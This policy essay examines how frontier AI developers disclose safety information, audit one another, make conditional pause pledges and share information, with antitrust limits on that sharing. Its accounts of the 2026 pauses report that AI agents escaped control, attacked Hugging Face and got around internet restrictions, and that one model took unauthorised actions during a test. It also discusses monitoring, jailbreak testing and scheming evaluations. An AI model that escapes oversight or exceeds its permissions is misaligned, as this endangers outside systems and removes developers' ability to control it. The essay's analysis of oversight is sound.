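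The institute's experts found that frontier safety frameworks rarely give a numerical threshold for when a developer must add safeguards. If the threshold were "significant help" to someone making a weapon, outsiders could argue indefinitely about whether a model had reached it. A trial could settle the question if the threshold were doubling a novice's chance of success, but none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the main model that the index assessed. Even a precise threshold may not bind the company. The experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

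Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. A company that revises a voluntary policy before acting on it has not broken the policy, but its rivals still have reason to give less weight to the next version.

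**Missing figures for resources.** Anthropic and OpenAI answered none of the transparency index's nine questions about computing power, including one on how a company divides it among its teams. Google answered one of the nine. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer disclosed how they divide theirs, so disclosure is possible. The leading companies had not promised to publish these figures, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. A developer could avoid revealing its total computing power by publishing only the share it uses for safety, though a rival would find that share as hard to interpret as any other safety budget.

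California accuses OpenAI of a more serious gap between what it said and what it did. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped. These are allegations in a case that had just begun when ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported it on 16 November.

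According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, OpenAI may have believed its own assurances. Rivals who trusted those assurances would have been misled by an honest mistake, since a developer cannot report problems its monitoring does not detect.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not say what the information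 was.

Researchers fired by OpenAI say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

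Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders would have to see the rule and the messages to judge this, and neither side has made enough public. A developer might want such a rule because an employee who explains a safety incident to an outsider may have to describe what an unreleased model can do.

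The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking openly, whichever side is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who do not know which conversations led to the dismissals may avoid conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

An invented example shows how much this could matter to a rival. Suppose an evaluator interviews five employees who know about a serious problem, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has an 83% chance of hearing about the problem. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 10%, this falls to 41%. Suppose also that the rival initially thinks the developer is 40% likely to be careful, and that careless developers have such a problem while careful ones do not. If the interviews turn up nothing, the rival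 should raise its estimate to 80% when each employee's chance is 30%, but only 53% when it is 10%. In the assurance game described earlier, the rival would choose to be safe at 80% and to go fast at 53%.

Staff protections showed signs of weakness before October. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies, and even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a complaint. Wang and colleagues had also given OpenAI no point for empowering its trust and safety teams, although it had the highest total score.

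Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is largely true of incidents that stay inside a company. But in this case Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. The dismissals do not show that METR's report was incomplete, but they give rivals a reason to ask what staff were free to say in any future evaluation.

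### What outside auditors could add

Some outsiders already test models, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra. But a test of a model shows little about how its developer made decisions. To find that out, someone has to examine internal records and talk to staff.

The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. A paid review can still have value, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. The arrangement is more worrying if the developer can also choose what the reviewer sees, withhold the findings or decline to rehire the reviewer.

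What the auditor checks also matters. Anthropic's framework provides for an outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures, and for outside reviews of its risk reports. A developer with weak procedures could easily pass the first kind of review. To review a risk report, the auditor must judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether they support the conclusions, which takes more expertise and better access to the model.

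Checking records could take fairly little work for some claims. Suppose a developer says it completed all 40 tests in a preregistered plan but skipped four. An auditor who picks ten tests at random and asks for their logs has a 70% chance of finding at least one gap, which was just enough to persuade the rival in the earlier audit example. The check would work only if the auditor chose the tests and could be sure that the logs were genuine. It would also not show whether the 40 tests were the right ones.

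OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other three signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. An internal team will probably see more than an auditor, but its members depend on the company for their jobs.

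If the companies keep the audit results private, as the accord allows, a rival will learn that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor was satisfied. It would help if the company published even a short statement of which claims the auditor examined, what access the company refused and whether it released anything against the auditor's advice. The company could do this without publishing a capability score.

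### Which claims a rival can check

| Safety claim | Who can check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| "We published a safety framework and a system card" | Any rival | The public record |
| "Our released model resists known attacks" | Any rival, in part | An ordinary customer account |
| "An outside institute tested this model" | Any rival | Confirmation from the institute |
| "We completed every test we planned" | An auditor | A plan made in advance and genuine test logs |
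| "We delayed the release to make it safer" | An auditor, in part | Internal schedules and messages from the time |
| "A tenth of our computing power goes to safety" | An auditor | Computing logs and an agreed definition of safety work |
| "Our staff can speak freely to evaluators" | An auditor, in part | Confidential interviews and the company's confidentiality rules |
| "Our monitoring misses nothing serious" | Nobody | Knowledge of failures that nobody has noticed |
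| "We will stop if a future model is too dangerous" | Nobody in advance | Knowledge of what the company's leaders will do |

Auditors can get a better idea of how well a developer's monitors work by planting known problems and counting how many the monitors catch. If they catch 95 of 100, rivals have some evidence that the monitors would catch similar problems, but not that they would catch behaviour nobody thought to plant. The best available evidence of whether a developer will keep its promises is what it did when pausing was expensive. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is evidence of this kind, though rivals still cannot tell whether OpenAI would pause again with more at stake.

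The claims any rival can check today are mostly about documents and released models. The trust argument depends more on what a developer gave up to be careful, such as time and computing power, and for now rivals mostly have to take the developer's word for that.

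## How AI developers have reacted to news of rivals' capability and caution

Rivals' actions after a disclosure may be the best evidence of whether they believed it, but one announcement often follows another by chance. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each announces a new safety measure every two months on average, at random times. After any announcement by the developer, there is a 78% chance that at least one rival will coincidentally announce a safety measure within a month.

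The order of events is more useful for ruling out a cause than for establishing one, because a measure that a rival began before the news cannot be a response to it. The case for influence is stronger when the rival copies something specific or says it is responding, though companies have reasons to describe their motives favorably.

### Three launches that alarmed competitors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal Google presentation with plans to speed up reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February.

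Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest known case of a developer loosening its safety reviews after a rival's success. However, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released widely. Google probably learned more from ChatGPT about how many people wanted to use the technology than about what OpenAI's version could do, and its search business was at stake.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January that it would be out in about two weeks, so its timing was probably not a response to R1. A developer can also react to a rival's progress by trying to slow the rival down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded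 to R1 with an essay arguing for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared its own "code red". According to press reports of an internal memo, Altman moved staff onto improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though one of its executives said the code red was not the reason for the timing. The company seems to have freed staff for ChatGPT by delaying other products, and there is no good public evidence that it cut safety testing.

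All three cases began with a product that people could use. OpenAI could not have prevented Google's reaction by keeping ChatGPT's test scores private. The cases therefore support the claim that competition makes developers hurry, but they are weak evidence about the effect of publishing capability results alone.

Capability news in 2026 also led to calls for restraint. Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* nine days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, at Anthropic and across the industry. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A developer that thinks everyone is close to losing control may react to a rival's progress differently from one that is worried only about market share.

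### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Anthropic (2026) credits its safety policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. It counts this as a success for its "race to the top", the idea that one company's good practice pushes others to improve. The three frameworks have a similar structure, so imitation is plausible. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting policies of this kind. Google DeepMind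 published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write one. Anthropic may have had more influence on the form of the frameworks than on the other companies' decisions to adopt them.

Regulation makes later adoption of safety frameworks even harder to interpret. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company that publishes a framework today may be complying with a law based on its rivals' frameworks rather than responding to the rivals themselves.

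In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how good practices might spread without regulation. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

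Unlike in the trust argument, the other company improves because it is losing staff, whether or not it feels safer about its rival. It may also improve only what recruits can see. Amodei gives no figures for this account, and he has an interest in it because he uses it to justify building advanced AI at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits value. He also objects that Anthropic pulls competitors into a race for capability while trying to lead the race on safety. Amodei accepts the tension, because the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the field.

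Several companies also strengthened their biological safeguards in similar ways in 2025. Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous content going into or coming out of the model. OpenAI applied its own "High" biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July. Anthropic notes that some companies adopted classifiers similar to its own. But OpenAI had introduced a monitor for biological risks with o3 in April, a month before Anthropic's announcement, so that monitor cannot have been a reaction to it. Both companies' models were becoming more knowledgeable about biology at about the same time, which is enough to explain most of the timing.

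### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Some policies say in advance how a developer will react to its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the trial version. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would have to:

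- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision. It lets OpenAI use a rival's carelessness as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, although the last condition prevents OpenAI from going below the rival's level. If the rival's safeguards were at 60 on some scale and OpenAI's were at 80, OpenAI could not go below 60.

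That limit works only if OpenAI knows how strong the rival's safeguards are. Suppose two developers both start with safeguards rated 80, both have this clause, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points. The first thinks the second is at 70 and drops to 75. The second thinks the first is at 65 and drops to 70. They could keep lowering their safeguards in turn, each believing it was still the more careful one. Clear evidence of each developer's safeguards would stop this, so a careful developer has a reason to publish such evidence even if its rivals would never copy its practices.

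Anthropic's original policy had no such condition. PC Gamer quotes the policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own because, if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened.

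Competition was only part of the stated reason. Anthropic also says that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. On safeguards, it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

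An appendix to the new policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | What it needs to know about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead | Their capabilities |
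| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Their capabilities and safety practices |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | The safeguard, how well it works and what it costs |

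The first row is evidence against the simple argument for keeping capabilities secret. If rivals hide how far behind they are, Anthropic may lack the "clear evidence" of a lead that would oblige it to slow down. Its commitment to slow down does not apply if rivals reveal that they are close.

The second row is a form of conditional safety, but one careless competitor is enough to stop it from applying. If three relevant competitors each independently have an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of their safety, the chance that all three do so is only 51%. A careful competitor that doesn't disclose its safety practices has the same effect as a careless one. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

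Neither of the first two commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the most dangerous situation in the race models. Anthropic would still have its company plan and might still delay, but the appendix would not require it to.

The revision could itself make other developers less careful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The policy's supporters can point out that six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. Rivals could see that restraint but could no longer count on it in advance. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026.

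OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its use for advanced security work. Both companies gave hacking ability as the reason for their restrictions, so they may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack are the best test so far of whether caution spreads.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
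| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face. OpenAI stops research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. |
| Late July | Anthropic reports two incidents of its own. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest run on hold. |
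| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large run. |
| About 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. |
| 12 September | The leaders of four developers endorse slower development. |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause, which lasts until 1 October. |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next large training run until at least January. |

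Anthropic disclosed a pause in some AI training two weeks after OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was over by then, it probably began before OpenAI's announcement. It is therefore doubtful that OpenAI's pause led to Anthropic's, although the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggests it did. OpenAI's example could still have encouraged Anthropic to talk about its pause, especially as Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models did not need one. Anthropic's two statements may have referred to different models or kinds of work.

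Anthropic also had its own reasons. One of its two incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system. An article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), connects these incidents with efforts in Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Developers facing similar accidents and the same threat of regulation may all become more careful without paying attention to each other's precautions.

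Some of the changes were similar. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and to stop suspicious activity if they could not resolve the alert. Nolan reports that Anthropic built a comparable system, which automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. But Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not prompt that decision.

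There is better evidence that developers reacted to the accident itself. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". OpenAI's disclosure of a failure gave rivals information about dangers in their own systems, which they could act on even if they distrusted OpenAI completely. Caution can spread this way without developers believing that others will be careful too, a belief central to the trust argument.

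The response to Amodei's essay also shows how quickly developers can agree in public. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Musk had not supported earlier calls for a slowdown, so his endorsement is at least a change of public position.

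Those endorsements required little of the people who made them. Amodei did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies did, and he later wrote that this work had begun. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing so specific in their posts. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

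The companies had other reasons to sound cautious that week. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggests that endorsing safety might have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports Altman's view that maintaining confidence in American developers justified the drawbacks of pacing. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had already raised at a staff meeting the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. Demand for Astra had also left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may give up less than usual by slowing some of its research. By 21 September, the companies were also facing an antitrust suit, which Scripps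 News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes.

OpenAI began its second pause because an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was broader than the first and covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. No rival is publicly known to have stopped training in response during those eleven days. Rivals might have thought the problem was specific to OpenAI's systems, or might have had too little time to react.

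### Anthropic's delay and the limits of restraint

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to a statement by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei says that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision.

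Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up almost half its lead. He thinks American companies usually lead Chinese models by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. In September he had said that the lead over Chinese models limits how far democracies can slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line that month, saying, according to Axios, that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". News of how close a rival is can therefore limit caution even among people who want to slow down.

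It is uncertain how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on the post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead someone inside the company to speak out.

In the announcement, Anthropic also told competitors that it would not start pretraining its next model before January. A rival that wanted to catch up could use that date to plan its training. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and that Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model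 that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. In early December, it was still too soon to tell whether OpenAI or anyone else would slow training or use the six weeks to get ahead.

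## Direct exchange of safety information between rival AI developers

Developers learned of most of these pauses and accidents from public posts, often weeks later. A private message could reach them sooner and include details too dangerous to publish. Since 2025, some leading developers have tested each other's models and shared warnings in confidence. In late 2026, three of them were planning a joint standards body.

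### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests, but left in place the models' training to refuse harmful requests.

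OpenAI compared the two Claude models with four of its own, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Following standing instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
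| Answering factual questions without browsing | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up |
| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

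These comparisons are rough. For the test with contradictory users, OpenAI's testers had found the attacks by working on particular models, then OpenAI replayed them on Claude. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had looked for its weak points. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automated grader's mistakes. A rival that saw only the raw score would have underestimated Claude's safety.

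The 70% refusal figure is also hard to interpret because declining questions reduces correct answers as well as mistakes. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. Out of 100 questions, a model that declines 70 gives 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that declines 10 gives 45 of each. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that Claude could detect when it was uncertain, and also as a limit on its usefulness.

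Neither company can have learned much about the other's capability. Both tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI says it was looking for worrying tendencies rather than estimating how much harm the models could do. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out, so Anthropic's findings described an older generation. The relaxed safeguards did let each company see behaviour that ordinary customers can't. OpenAI's post quotes passages from Opus 4's reasoning, including one in which the model recognised an attack, planned to return nothing and then revealed the password, but a few passages like that would hardly help a rival train a better model.

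Anthropic's tests covered some areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard tools for the next round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic hoped the exercise would help the field settle on good practices.

A developer would find it harder to fake the results of a rival's test than its own system card, and one that expected embarrassing results would have been less likely to take part. But the exercise covered only how finished models behave. Neither company could learn from it how much time and computing power the other spends on safety, or how the other handles models before release, and the trust argument depends mostly on these practices.

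### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that the leading American developers set up in 2023. In November 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information in March 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

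- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or tamper with them, including who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking, in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or in acting autonomously.

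Only members receive the information. Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had helped notify researchers at other members when Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. They have also used the channel to develop test data and guidance for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

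The update does not give the number of reports or any example of a member fixing a model because of one. Outsiders cannot tell whether all the members contribute or most contributions come from one or two.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, sharing it helps the other developers learn of it sooner. Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance per week of discovering it. A developer working alone would take ten weeks on average. If whoever finds it first tells the others, the average falls to about two weeks. The recipients don't have to trust the sender, because they can try the jailbreak on their own models.

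A report on a capability of concern gives away much more. If a member tells the other five that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, they can check their own models for the same ability and prepare defences, but they also learn that the sender developed this ability first. Restricting the report to members keeps it from criminals, but the members include the competitors most likely to respond by speeding up their own development.

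The Forum has been open about sharing capability information. It opened its first announcement by saying that members would share information about "capability advances", a broader phrase than the name of the third category. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, a later overview, uses only the narrower name. In testimony prepared for a June 2026 hearing, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed frontier capabilities first among the information shared through the private channel. The agreement permits sharing only to manage serious risks, but that limit does not exclude capability information.

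### Plans for a self-regulator

The leaders of the three companies started 2026 with different ideas about who should oversee them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set out their positions in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Google had proposed a FINRA-style body in June, according to Lawfare.

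By September the three companies were working on something close to Hassabis's version. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the plan.

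The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had become public by early December.

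*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, can fine them and bar them from the industry, but nobody has said what the new authority could do to a developer that hid an incident.

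It is also undecided whether the body would test models itself, according to a Chinese account of the plan (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Some people in the working group think the US government's testing centre lacks the resources to do enough. If the new body ran capability tests, it would hold confidential scores for several rivals while depending on some of them for money. If it only certified auditors and collected incident reports, it would need to know much less about the models' capabilities.

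Common rules for reporting incidents could be useful even without penalties. If one developer counts every attempt by a model to escape its test environment and reports 40, while another counts only successful escapes and reports none, the first looks more dangerous but may just have better monitoring. Rivals can't learn much about each other's safety from incident reports until they agree on what to count.

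### Incident alerts under the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, addresses the same problem. Its full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The wording on what they will do is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, of sharing timely information about serious ones, including between AI companies, and of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

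The declaration sets no deadline for an alert and does not define a serious incident. A developer could therefore sign it, have a serious accident, tell no rival and still not clearly break it. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

The text usefully covers "precursor signals" of serious harm as well as accidents, so a developer could warn others when a model nearly escapes. Near misses are more common than disasters, and a developer can usually describe a near miss with less fear of a lawsuit.

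Developers that sign the declaration commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that readers can compare them. A common format would help governments, but it would also make it easier for each developer to see how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The lists of the other signatories differ slightly. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

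### Four exchanges and antitrust law

Developers who are cautious about talking to each other usually cite competition law. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits, but they judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers the antitrust risks to AI developers of limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The risk depends on what information they exchange.

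A jailbreak report is the easiest exchange to defend. For example, Anthropic might tell OpenAI that a certain piece of text makes several companies' models explain how to build a weapon. The report would contain nothing about prices, customers or plans, and customers would benefit when OpenAI fixed the flaw.

Sharing a test method is also fairly safe as long as its use is voluntary. It becomes riskier when leading companies make the test a condition for doing business. A test that costs $5 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10% to the cost of a $50 million model. Smaller competitors could reasonably complain that the leaders had designed the standard to keep them out, and 李 reports that some people already have this worry about the proposed standards body.

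A developer might want to warn rivals that in six weeks it will release a model that can find software flaws, so that they can patch their systems. But the rivals could also use the date to time their own launches, or ease off because they know nothing is coming sooner. This is why private exchanges of future plans between competitors tend to look suspicious. The developer could instead give the date to a government agency, or publish it so that customers learn it too. Even a public announcement could cause trouble if it looked like an invitation to coordinate.

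Two developers might agree not to release their next models until both have finished three more months of testing. This is close to an agreement to limit output, because it makes customers wait longer for better products. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

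The exchange that would do most to slow a race is therefore the hardest to defend legally. A developer can still delay on its own, and can publish a policy saying how it will respond to what rivals do, as Anthropic has. Courts generally look for evidence of an agreement, and companies have not necessarily made one by reacting to each other's public conduct. This arrangement is weaker than a promise because either side can change its policy at any time.

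### Whether developers need an exemption

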